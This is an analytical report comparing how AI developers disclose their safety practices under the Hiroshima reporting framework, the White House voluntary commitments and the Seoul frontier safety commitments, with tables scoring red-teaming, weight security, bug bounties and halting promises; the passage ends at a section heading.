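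Several other organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". Many of these answers were probably fair. For example, companies that sell software to other businesses often leave control of the data to their customers, so a question about curating training data has little to do with their work. The German consultancy Data Privacy and AI mainly supports other organisations' AI development, so it described how it advises clients.

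About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other websites, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers. Some links added detail to an answer, while others were given in place of the answer. Bogen and colleagues found that larger companies were more likely to link, because they had already published a lot, and that smaller ones tended to write out their answers. The companies with the most to report can therefore give the least detail on the form itself. Links also make it hard to track changes over time, because a company can rewrite the linked page at any time, and a later reader will not know what the answer was in 2025.

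The reports are hard to compare even where companies answered in full. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. A reader comparing how two companies test their latest models may find that one described only its general policy. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) also attributes the wide variation partly to the unstructured form.

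#### Answers that look complete

Answers that appear complete have a more serious problem. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does.

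They found this weakness to be worse on accountability and risk than on privacy. Companies wrote little about how they assign responsibility or carry out their safeguards. Smaller developers often gave detailed answers on risk assessment and testing but said little about governance, perhaps because they had few formal structures to describe. The smaller developers' reports therefore give some support to the view that companies skip accountability, but much less to the view that they skip safety.

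#### Provenance and civil society

The OECD's analysis is less critical. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure. But its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, identifies two weak areas.

Provenance measures show where a piece of content came from. Most organisations tell users through their policies or product design that AI is involved. Watermarks and cryptographic labels were mostly at the pilot stage, at larger firms. This is partly because some of the organisations that filed reports, such as telecoms operators and consultancies, may not generate images for the public.

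Many organisations reported working with academics and governments, but fewer reported working with civil society groups. This gap is probably real. The questionnaire includes direct questions about civil society in two places, and companies have a strong incentive to list their partners, so the finding is more convincing than most based on self-reports.

### Four developers on four subjects

The table below compares the reports that the largest developers (Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) filed under the same title in April 2025. An answer is "specific" if it names something an outsider could look up, such as a rule, a tester, a court case or a product. It is "general" if it describes a practice without such details, and "missing" if the report only links to another page.

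| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Specific: a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, a "Critical" one before further development | General: describes "Critical Capability Levels" without stating one or a required response | Specific: names three dangerous capabilities and promises a pause if it cannot reduce a risk enough | Missing |
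| Incident reporting | General: lists channels for sharing, to be used "when appropriate" | General: mentions company blogs, with one linked example | Specific: describes legal action against a group that misused its AI services | General: cites one industry agreement |
| Outside testing | Specific: names METR, Apollo and the US and UK AI safety institutes | General: names a model, Gemini 1.5, but no testers | General: refers to expert "external actors" without naming any | Missing |
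| Content provenance | Specific: labels on images and video, watermarks on audio | Specific: SynthID watermarks | Specific: labels on images from Bing Image Creator | Missing |

Some of these classifications are close calls. For example, Google's answer on outside testing mentions that some testers of Gemini 1.5 worked full-time and others one or two days a week, and that a government body was among them. It counts as general because it doesn't name the testers, so nobody can check the account with them.

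Amazon's report came half a year later and covers only its Nova models. It is specific on three of the subjects. Amazon promises to put safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities, names METR and Nemesys Insights as outside testers of Nova Premier, and describes invisible watermarks on content from three of its models. However, it names the testers in its answer to a question about vulnerabilities. Its answer to the question on outside expertise lists partnerships in general terms, so anyone comparing answers to that question alone would underrate Amazon.

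#### Incidents

Companies gave their most specific answers on content provenance and some of their vaguest on incident reporting. OpenAI wrote that it shares information about incidents with customers, with regulators where the law requires it, and with the public when the incidents have "broader impact", but its answer does not describe any incident. Elsewhere, it links to its reports on influence operations that had used its models, which concern other people's misconduct.

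Microsoft's specific answer has the same limitation. In its court case, criminals had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, and Microsoft was the injured party. Microsoft also reported that none of its AI incidents in 2024 resulted from a malfunction or arose during benign use. This claim depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident, and no outsider has checked it.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all cited an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Google mentioned it at least four times. In its own assessment of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. It also found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents or on any commitment by the company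 to notify governments, though it credited OpenAI with regular reports on malicious use. In this case, the outside assessment is consistent with the vague self-report.

#### Anthropic's links

Anthropic's report relies on links more than any other company's. Of its 39 answers, 32 only link to other Anthropic pages, mostly its Transparency Hub. The report answers three questions without a link: the yes-or-no question, one on staff training, and one on how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system. The other four answers combine a link with a little information.

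There is a reasonable case for linking to the hub, because Anthropic updates it with each new model and a copy on the form would soon be out of date. But the OECD presents comparability as one of the framework's purposes, and answering with a link defeats that purpose. "Missing" in the table therefore describes only Anthropic's report, not its practices, which the linked pages may well cover in detail.

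### One question in full

The question on outside expertise asks whether and how the organisation uses independent outside experts to identify and assess risks, and whether third parties can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities.

OpenAI answered this question with "Yes" and a reference to its answer on testing, three questions earlier. Anthropic answered by naming two sections of its Transparency Hub. For each report, the table includes information found by following references within the report, but not links to other websites.

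| What a reader might ask | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company use outside experts? | Yes | Only implied, by a linked section called "Internal and External Risk Assessments" |
| Who are they? | METR, Apollo, the US and UK AI safety institutes, and a network of outside red-teamers | No answer |
| Which models did they test? | GPT-4o and o1, as examples | No answer |
| How much access did they have? | Over 100 red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o, over several months before release; no details for METR, Apollo or the institutes | No answer |
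| What did they find? | No findings in the report; OpenAI publishes them "where possible and relevant" | No answer |
| Can third parties report problems? | Yes, through a bug bounty, a disclosure policy and a feedback form | Only a reference to a section on monitoring |

OpenAI's answer is much more useful than a company writing only that it consults experts. It is also more credible, because OpenAI names METR and Apollo, separate organisations that could publicly contradict a false statement about their work.

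OpenAI does not state whether the outside testers could have delayed a release or were free to publish their findings, both of which bear on how independent the testing was. It also chose its own examples. It links elsewhere in the report to system cards (documents on a model's abilities and safety tests) for 11 models and products, but it gives details of outside testing for only two, so a reader cannot tell how many of the other nine had comparable tests.

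A study that scored the answers to this question would give OpenAI a high mark and Anthropic close to zero, even if the two companies did similar amounts of outside testing, because the scores would reflect how much each company wrote on the form.

Companies can also refer readers to an earlier answer that fits the question poorly. In response to another question, on whether it takes part in joint projects and research on AI safety and risk evaluation, OpenAI referred the reader to its answer on content provenance, which covers watermarks, media labels and related funding. Other parts of its report would have answered the question better.

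### Whether to rank the reports

The University of Tokyo researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports, and the proposal drew objections. The OECD also found that participants "strongly object" to ranking. Participants argued that it could penalise honesty and deter organisations from joining, and they wanted readers to treat the reports as good-faith contributions.

A serious concern about scoring these reports is that it could penalize honesty. Microsoft wrote that current methods of evaluating AI, including its own internal tests, have "numerous limitations", and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. This is one of the most candid passages in the large developers' reports, yet a careless scorer could easily mark Microsoft below a company that described its tests with complete confidence. It would also make little sense to score a school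 and a developer of frontier models on the same scale.

The argument that ranking companies would deter them from taking part is weaker. Meta and xAI stayed out of a framework that had no ranking, so they had some other reason. Ranking might still lead some participants to leave, since leaving would have few consequences for them, but the only evidence for this is predictions from the participants themselves, who would be ranked.

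Bogen and colleagues argue that reporting becomes more valuable when readers can tell strong practices from weak ones. A company with unusually good safeguards gains little from a report that looks much like everyone else's, and a business can't use such reports to choose an AI supplier. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

They want readers to be able to filter reports by an organisation's size and role, and companies to provide more figures, answer on the form itself, and explain any links. They also recommend identifying which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who reviewed them, and what the auditor found. They don't propose a ranking, which would help readers less than these audit details because it wouldn't separate checked claims from unchecked ones.

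The participants' objections apply mainly to a single overall score, and much less to comparisons of similar companies on one question, particularly if those comparisons give credit for stated limitations. An overall ranking of the 2025 reports would mostly have rewarded companies for writing their answers out in full.

### Version 2.0

The OECD heard complaints that the form was unclear and hard to complete, especially for small firms. The OECD says organisations from seven countries tested a revised form before it was launched in Paris on 28 May 2026.

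The biggest change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is that organisations select one or, where the form allows it, several of the listed answers. They also state their role, such as model developer, application developer or deployer, so they can focus on the questions relevant to it. A separate field lets them name the tools and metrics they use, which the OECD links to its existing catalogue of such tools.

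#### Safety and accountability in the new form

The OECD announced one safety-related addition, coverage of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It did not say that it had removed any safety or accountability questions, but it also did not compare the old and new forms question by question. It is therefore safer to judge the new version by how it collects answers than to assume that it asks for more or less on either subject.

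Sorting organisations by role is a sensible improvement. It should reduce the number of "not applicable" answers, because a deployer that concentrates on its own part of the form has less reason to explain that it does not train models. A fall in skipped items between 2025 and 2026 would therefore not show that companies had become more open.

Listed answers make reports easier to compare and prevent companies from answering mainly with links. But if companies only tick a box for outside testing, readers cannot tell how thorough the testing was. In the 2025 reports, readers could see the difference between OpenAI's answer on testing and Microsoft's because OpenAI had to write an answer and chose to give names. The field for tools and metrics could preserve some of that detail if companies use it well.

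Listed answers also make false or exaggerated claims quicker to produce. A company can select an answer about its incident process without knowing any details, but if it had to describe the process in its own words, it might reveal that it didn't have one.

#### Who has filed since

The OECD list has 35 reports for 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The other 19 came from organisations that had not reported in 2025.

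Ten of the newcomers are French, while no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the new version, so its encouragement may have raised participation as much as the simpler form did. Many of the newcomers use AI or build products with it but do not train large models. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

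Nine organisations from the first round had not reported again in more than 12 months. They included Amazon, AI21 Labs, Preferred Networks and SoftBank. Five of the nine, including Amazon, had pledged in May to use the new version. Their old reports were still on the OECD's public list, with nothing to show that an update was overdue.

The number of reports rose by 40% from 2025 to 2026, but the 2026 reports cover fewer developers of large models. Cohere was the most prominent addition among these developers, and Meta and xAI were still absent.

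## The White House commitments scored item by item

The White House signatories never had a reporting form like the Hiroshima questionnaire, so anyone checking whether they kept their promises has to look for the evidence. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, scoring all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024.

### Eight commitments and 30 indicators

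The White House grouped the commitments under three headings: safety (red-teaming and information sharing), security (model weights and third-party reporting) and trust (the other four). Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
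|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external tests for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | Exchanging information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | Cybersecurity and protection against insiders for unreleased weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
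| Content provenance | Ways to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | Reports on what models can do, their limits, proper uses and risks | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, bias, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | AI for problems such as cancer and climate change; public education | 3 | 35% | 5 |

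The longer version of the study by Wang and colleagues contains the individual scores and the average for each commitment. The version published at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025 gives an overall average of 53.3% in its results section but 54% in its abstract, and the conference's web page for the study gives 52%. The 53.3% figure is the most reliable because it matches the individual scores, which add up to 256 out of 480 points.

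The scores give some support to the view that companies neglect safety. Companies earned 46% of the points under the safety heading and about a quarter of those under security, compared with 64% under trust.

However, content provenance raises the trust figure considerably. Half the companies received all four provenance points automatically because their main models do not produce audio or images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged about 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment. Only Apple received no points, because it had said it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it did. Without provenance, the trust score falls to 55%. Removing every point that companies received for items that did not apply to them would lower the overall average to about 50%.

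### The spread between companies

| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

These percentages follow the individual scores. The text of the published version puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37%.

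The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose information-sharing agreement several companies cited in their Hiroshima reports. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Each member received two points for sharing information because it belonged to the Forum, but those points account for at most 7 percentage points of the gap.

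Early signatories also scored higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better, since even the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. But six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest of the September group. Signing early may therefore matter less than being a leading developer. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score is hard to compare with the others.

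### How a company gains or loses points on red-teaming

The red-teaming commitment has three indicators. To earn the point for internal tests, a company has to distinguish them from tests by outsiders and show that they cover misuse, societal risks and national security. The point for external tests requires an organised exercise with independent experts, and the company has to describe what the experts did. The last indicator requires tests for every risk listed in the commitment: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use and interaction with other systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias.

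| Indicator | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Point: documents them in the system card for its o1 model | Point: describes a company-wide red team and tests of Gemini | Point: has a dedicated AI red team | No point: reports 19 exercises but not the risks they covered |
| External tests | Point: runs a network of outside experts | Point: worked with independent groups and joined a public challenge | No point: unclear whether outsiders tested its models | No point: reports two exercises but gives too little detail |
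| Full range of risks | Point: covers the whole list | No point: nothing on tool use and system interaction | No point: nothing on self-replication | No point: no evidence |
| Score | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Salesforce scored zero despite reporting 21 testing exercises. Cohere gave no evidence of internal tests but scored 33% for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got their points for external testing in the same way. This scoring was generous, because the companies had promised to draw on independent experts for all major releases within the scope of the commitments, and a 2023 event could not have tested the models that Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI released in 2024. The scores therefore do not show that Cohere tests its models more than Salesforce does.

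Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering the full range of risks, which required covering every category. Google missed only tool use, while Nvidia missed several categories, including weapons and cyber capabilities. The scorers may have been more lenient with Anthropic than with Google. In explaining Anthropic's point, they mentioned national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use.

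### What nearly every company reports

All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models or systems can do. They would probably have reported this without any commitment, because customers need to know what they are buying. All except Apple also listed uses they prohibit or advise against, which helps protect the company if a customer misuses the product.

Public reporting has a high average mainly because companies earned 86% of the points on four of its seven indicators, which cover the product's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. On the other three, which cover safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing, companies earned only 35%, the same as for red-teaming. Amazon, Google and Meta all described adversarial testing of their models without publishing the results.

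This probably explains why an earlier enquiry seemed to reach a different conclusion. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of it on public reporting, in an article for MIT Technology Review. If public reporting means publishing test results, the two findings are consistent.

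On information sharing, all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

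None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, which reflects the strictness of the test more than the companies' conduct. The scorers required a sustained programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. They rejected a $2 million AI education fund launched by Microsoft and OpenAI because its description mentioned only capabilities.

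### Model weight security

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for cybersecurity practices that protect their model weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for limiting which employees can access the weights. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, and no company provided evidence for all three measures.

The study contains two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir in two ways. The individual scores give Palantir full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models, while the abstract counts it among the 11 companies with zero. Neither treatment is satisfactory, because the commitment does not apply to Palantir. Without Palantir, the average is 18% and 10 of 15 companies score zero. The commitment ranks last whether or not Palantir is included.

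Other zeros are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, but Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of theirs. Once weights are public, as with Meta's Llama 3.3, they don't need protection from theft. The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so these companies still had weights to protect before release, and perhaps those of other models that they kept private.

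The scorers were strict about evidence, but not always consistently. Cohere wrote that it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it for their role, and was denied the point because infrastructure is not the same as model weights. Google got the same point for restricting access to staff with a business need, although the recorded reason doesn't mention weights either. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients but got no credit for them because neither clearly stated that it used those services to protect its own models.

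Companies may also have a good reason to say little, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that at least one company met each indicator, so others could disclose more without weakening their security. Their argument is convincing for insider threats, because Anthropic earned its point by disclosing that it had a programme. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, where the scorers required a company to describe controls specific to its model weights and did not accept general good practice.

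### Bug bounties

The low score for third-party reporting depends partly on how Wang and colleagues divided the commitment. The White House text asks companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting flaws in their AI systems, *or* to include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme. The researchers made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one, as the text allows, could score only 50%.

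Five companies lost a point on third-party reporting because the scoring required them both to extend an existing programme and to create a new one. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta only extended existing programmes, while Inflection created a new one but had no existing one to extend. If either were enough, 8 of the 16 companies would have met the commitment, and the average score would rise from 34% to 50%. Third-party reporting would then no longer be among the weakest commitments, although the other eight companies would still score zero.

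Wang and colleagues may have been too generous in scoring what the bounties covered. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. He said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important ones such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, saying it had expanded its programme to cover model issues. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because although the programme may have changed between them, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 source for both points.

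Stein-Perlman blamed the commitment's wording, which is so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complies. A company could therefore comply without paying anyone to report the flaws that matter most for safety.

### Scores and conduct

Wang and colleagues scored companies on disclosure rather than conduct, using only what the companies had published about themselves and excluding leaks, news reports and outside analyses. The researchers considered this fairer because it let companies control their own scores, but it also meant that outside evidence against a company could not lower its score.

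OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming show the problem. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's internal tests into a single week, and quotes a whistleblower as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The report does not contradict the score from Wang and colleagues, who assessed a later model, o1, but they would have had to ignore it even if it had been about o1.

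At least one of the missing items was something the company was not doing. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta tested its models for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson had told Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically, though it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor.

The researchers acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish, and that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires them to publish anything. They defend their approach by pointing out that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. That justifies criticising companies for their silence, but a low score is not evidence of a broken promise, because a company could keep all the commitments other than public reporting and still score zero on most of them.

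The individual scores are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because companies earned about half the points. The whole team settled the remaining 117 items by discussion. With about seven disputed items per company, OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little.

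Some of the scores look inconsistent. OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations because its description was not comprehensive, but Google earned it for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere earned it for listing the languages its model supports. The researchers attribute this partly to the commitments, which don't define what would be enough. Where the wording was especially vague, they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

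The broad findings are much more reliable than the ranking. No plausible rescoring would bring Apple close to OpenAI, or show companies to be as open about test results as about capabilities.

### What companies said when asked

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each commitment. It also asked about a separate accord on AI and elections, which many of the same companies had signed that February. The published correspondence contains replies on the White House commitments from six companies. Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Palantir answered item by item, while Amazon (2025) and Stability AI replied more generally. Microsoft's written reply covered only the election accord.

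Their answers on model weights can be compared with the scores for the period that had just ended.

| Company | Score to the end of 2024 | What it told the Brennan Center in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 of 3 | Restricts access to training environments and takes measures against theft of its weights |
| Google | 1 of 3 | Keeps its models on its own infrastructure under its security framework; says nothing specific about insiders |
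| Amazon | 1 of 3 | Describes encryption of customers' data; does not mention its own weights |
| Inflection | 0 of 3 | Encrypts its weights and limits access to authorised staff who have passed extra background checks |
| Stability AI | 0 of 3 | Hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024; does not mention weights |
| Palantir | Not applicable | Has "limited exposure" because it does not focus on developing foundation models |

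Inflection's reply shows how much a score can depend on whether anyone asks the company. If Inflection had published the same two sentences a month earlier, it would probably have earned two of the three points. Nobody has checked whether the sentences are true, but the same goes for most of the claims that earned other companies points.

Inflection was also unusually frank about its gaps. It told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system, although it had received full marks for provenance because its main models produce only text. In 2023, it had written that it commissioned outside experts for red-teaming, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because it provided no details. In its later reply to the Brennan Center, Inflection said it was "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, which suggests that Wang and colleagues were right to be cautious.

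Many items in the longer replies do not quite match the commitment. Under information sharing, Google listed signing the Seoul commitments and working on a public safety benchmark, neither of which involves sharing confidential information with a government or competitor. Wang and colleagues had rejected a similar claim from Meta, which counted public documents on its models as information sharing. OpenAI listed case studies of customers, including the jobs site Indeed and the drug company Moderna, under helping citizens understand AI. These may be informative, but they are closer to marketing than to public education.

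Palantir answered all eight items but noted that most were designed for developers of foundation models. On red-teaming, it instead described how it tests and evaluates AI systems. This was a reasonable response to a poorly targeted item, and it supports one of the main recommendations by Wang and colleagues, that commitments should be tailored to what each company does. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they run.

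The replies on the White House commitments never received a published rating. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed only the election accord, according to its appendix on method. The centre accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, so its ratings measure how complete and substantial the replies were.

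### The commitments after January 2025

As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, reported that only a handful of companies were commenting publicly on whether they would keep the commitments made to the outgoing administration. The other companies' silence did not amount to withdrawal, but it showed that few were ready to renew their promise publicly.

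The companies' replies to the Brennan Center are slightly more encouraging. Amazon wrote on 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration, that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Stability AI had reported progress a week earlier. Palantir, replying just before the inauguration, said it still believed it had an important role to play. However, the Brennan Center had asked about progress so far, and none of these companies promised to keep to the commitments in future.

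Wang and colleagues point out that the new administration did not undo the commitments when it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. All the companies except Apple had made their commitments before Biden issued the order, and the commitments did not depend on it.

The commitments are supposed to last until regulation on the same issues replaces them, but the text does not specify which government's regulation counts. A company that wanted to leave could argue that a state or European law had already replaced them, while a critic could reply that only a federal law would count.

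If the commitments still apply, they cover more models than they did at first. The models of July 2023 set the threshold for the first signatories, and by late 2026 almost every new flagship model from a leading developer is more powerful than those models.

No later study has repeated the scoring on the same 30 indicators for 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish what they had done about each such commitment within six months of making it. They praised Anthropic for a similar web page, which matched its actions to its promises under several frameworks. The nearest equivalent from other signatories is a Hiroshima report, which covers many of the same subjects, but not all of those signatories have filed one.

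The White House created no procedure for leaving the commitments, and no office asks companies whether they still consider themselves bound. A company can therefore stop acting on them without telling anyone, and the archived Biden White House website will still list it as a signatory.

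## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies published

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments set a deadline of February 2025 for each signatory to publish a safety framework. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company published one and compare its contents with what the company had agreed to include.

### The eight commitments

In the official text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies agreed to:

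1. Assess the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it.
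5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and check that the safeguards are still adequate.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources within the company, and keep reviewing its internal governance.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the first six commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
8. Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess their risks, their framework and their adherence to it.

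The Seoul commitments are most detailed on thresholds. Companies should define them with input from trusted actors, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The governments did not ask for numbers, so a company could describe a threshold in words if it also described a test for whether a model had crossed it.

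Only the fourth commitment could make a company give up a product. But the company sets the threshold, tests its own model against it, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

The text also has two loopholes. It covers only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company whose models are less capable can argue that it has nothing to report. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which arguably allows it to depart from the promise not to deploy, as long as it still manages its risks effectively.

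### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR. The four companies that joined after the summit were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK and Republic of Korea governments last added names to the official list on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
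| After the summit, by the deadline | Magic and Naver (2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft (February 2025) |
| Draft by the deadline, final version later | xAI (February and August 2025) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| None by the end of 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
| None by June 2026 | Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Unclear | IBM, Samsung |

Five companies published their first framework in the month of the deadline, which suggests that setting a date made a difference. The three developers with the longest record already had frameworks when they signed, so they mainly had to continue what they were doing. The exact publication date of Nvidia's framework is uncertain, but METR (2025) was already comparing it with others in March.

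None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a safety framework by November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specific to China, because eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish. The failure rate was still much higher among the Chinese companies (three of three, compared with five of the other 17), but three companies are too few to support a general conclusion.

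IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. METR lists no framework from either, and the count of non-publishers reaches eight only if both are included. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six non-publishers and counts IBM and Samsung as neither publishers nor non-publishers. The publication rate is 60% if the two companies count as non-publishers and 67% if they are excluded. The lower figure is fairer because both companies pledged to publish a framework, and a company that believed it had no frontier models could have said so in a one-page framework.

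Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Giving the office a framework would help regulators, but it would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of the policies in their published frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry is another self-report, based on the company's answer to a survey.

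### What the frameworks contain

METR and Stelling's team examined the same 12 frameworks in late 2025. METR recorded which of nine common elements appeared in each one. Stelling's team, working at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria and gave lower scores to language such as "we may consider" than to firm promises.

| Seoul commitment | Frameworks with a related element (METR) | Scores on related criteria (Stelling and colleagues) |
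|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 9 cover the timing or frequency of tests; 7 aim to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 companies at 10% or below on frequency |
| Thresholds | 9 | 8 at 10% or below on numerical thresholds |
| Safeguards | 12 on deployment; 11 on model weight security | From 0% (Naver and xAI) to 74% (Amazon) on security measures |
| Halting | 9 on deployment; 8 on development | None above 50%; 8 at 25% or below |
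| Continued investment | 12 cover updates to the policy | 6 at 10% or below on checking that safeguards still work |
| Internal accountability | 12 | 8 at 0% on having an executive risk officer; 7 at 0% on internal audit |
| Public transparency | No separate count | From 0% to 77% (Anthropic) on sharing test results |
| Outside involvement | No separate count | All 12 at 0% on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings |

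The two sets of results differ because METR measured whether an element was present and SaferAI measured how precise it was. For example, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR counted xAI among the 11 companies that cover model weight security, while SaferAI gave it 0% because xAI did not describe the standards. METR also found that nine companies covered how often they test their models, but SaferAI scored only five companies above 10%, so at least four of those nine must have scored 10% or less.

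A company that includes a heading for every Seoul commitment can therefore look nearly complete in METR's count and nearly empty in SaferAI's scores. METR's count is the better guide to which commitments a company left out entirely, while SaferAI's scores are more useful for judging whether an outsider could tell if a company broke its commitments.

#### Both halves of the halting promise

The Seoul promise covers both developing and deploying a model. METR's lists show that six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had set conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had set them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither.

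Only 6 of the 20 signatories had written down both halves of the promise, to halt development and to halt deployment. A company that halts only deployment could still finish a dangerous model and use it internally, and someone could steal it.

Even the six companies made limited promises. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest level of capability, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Meta promised to stop work if safeguards failed, but only on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That promise might not cover a model that made an attack much easier but wasn't the only way to carry it out.

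#### Explaining the thresholds

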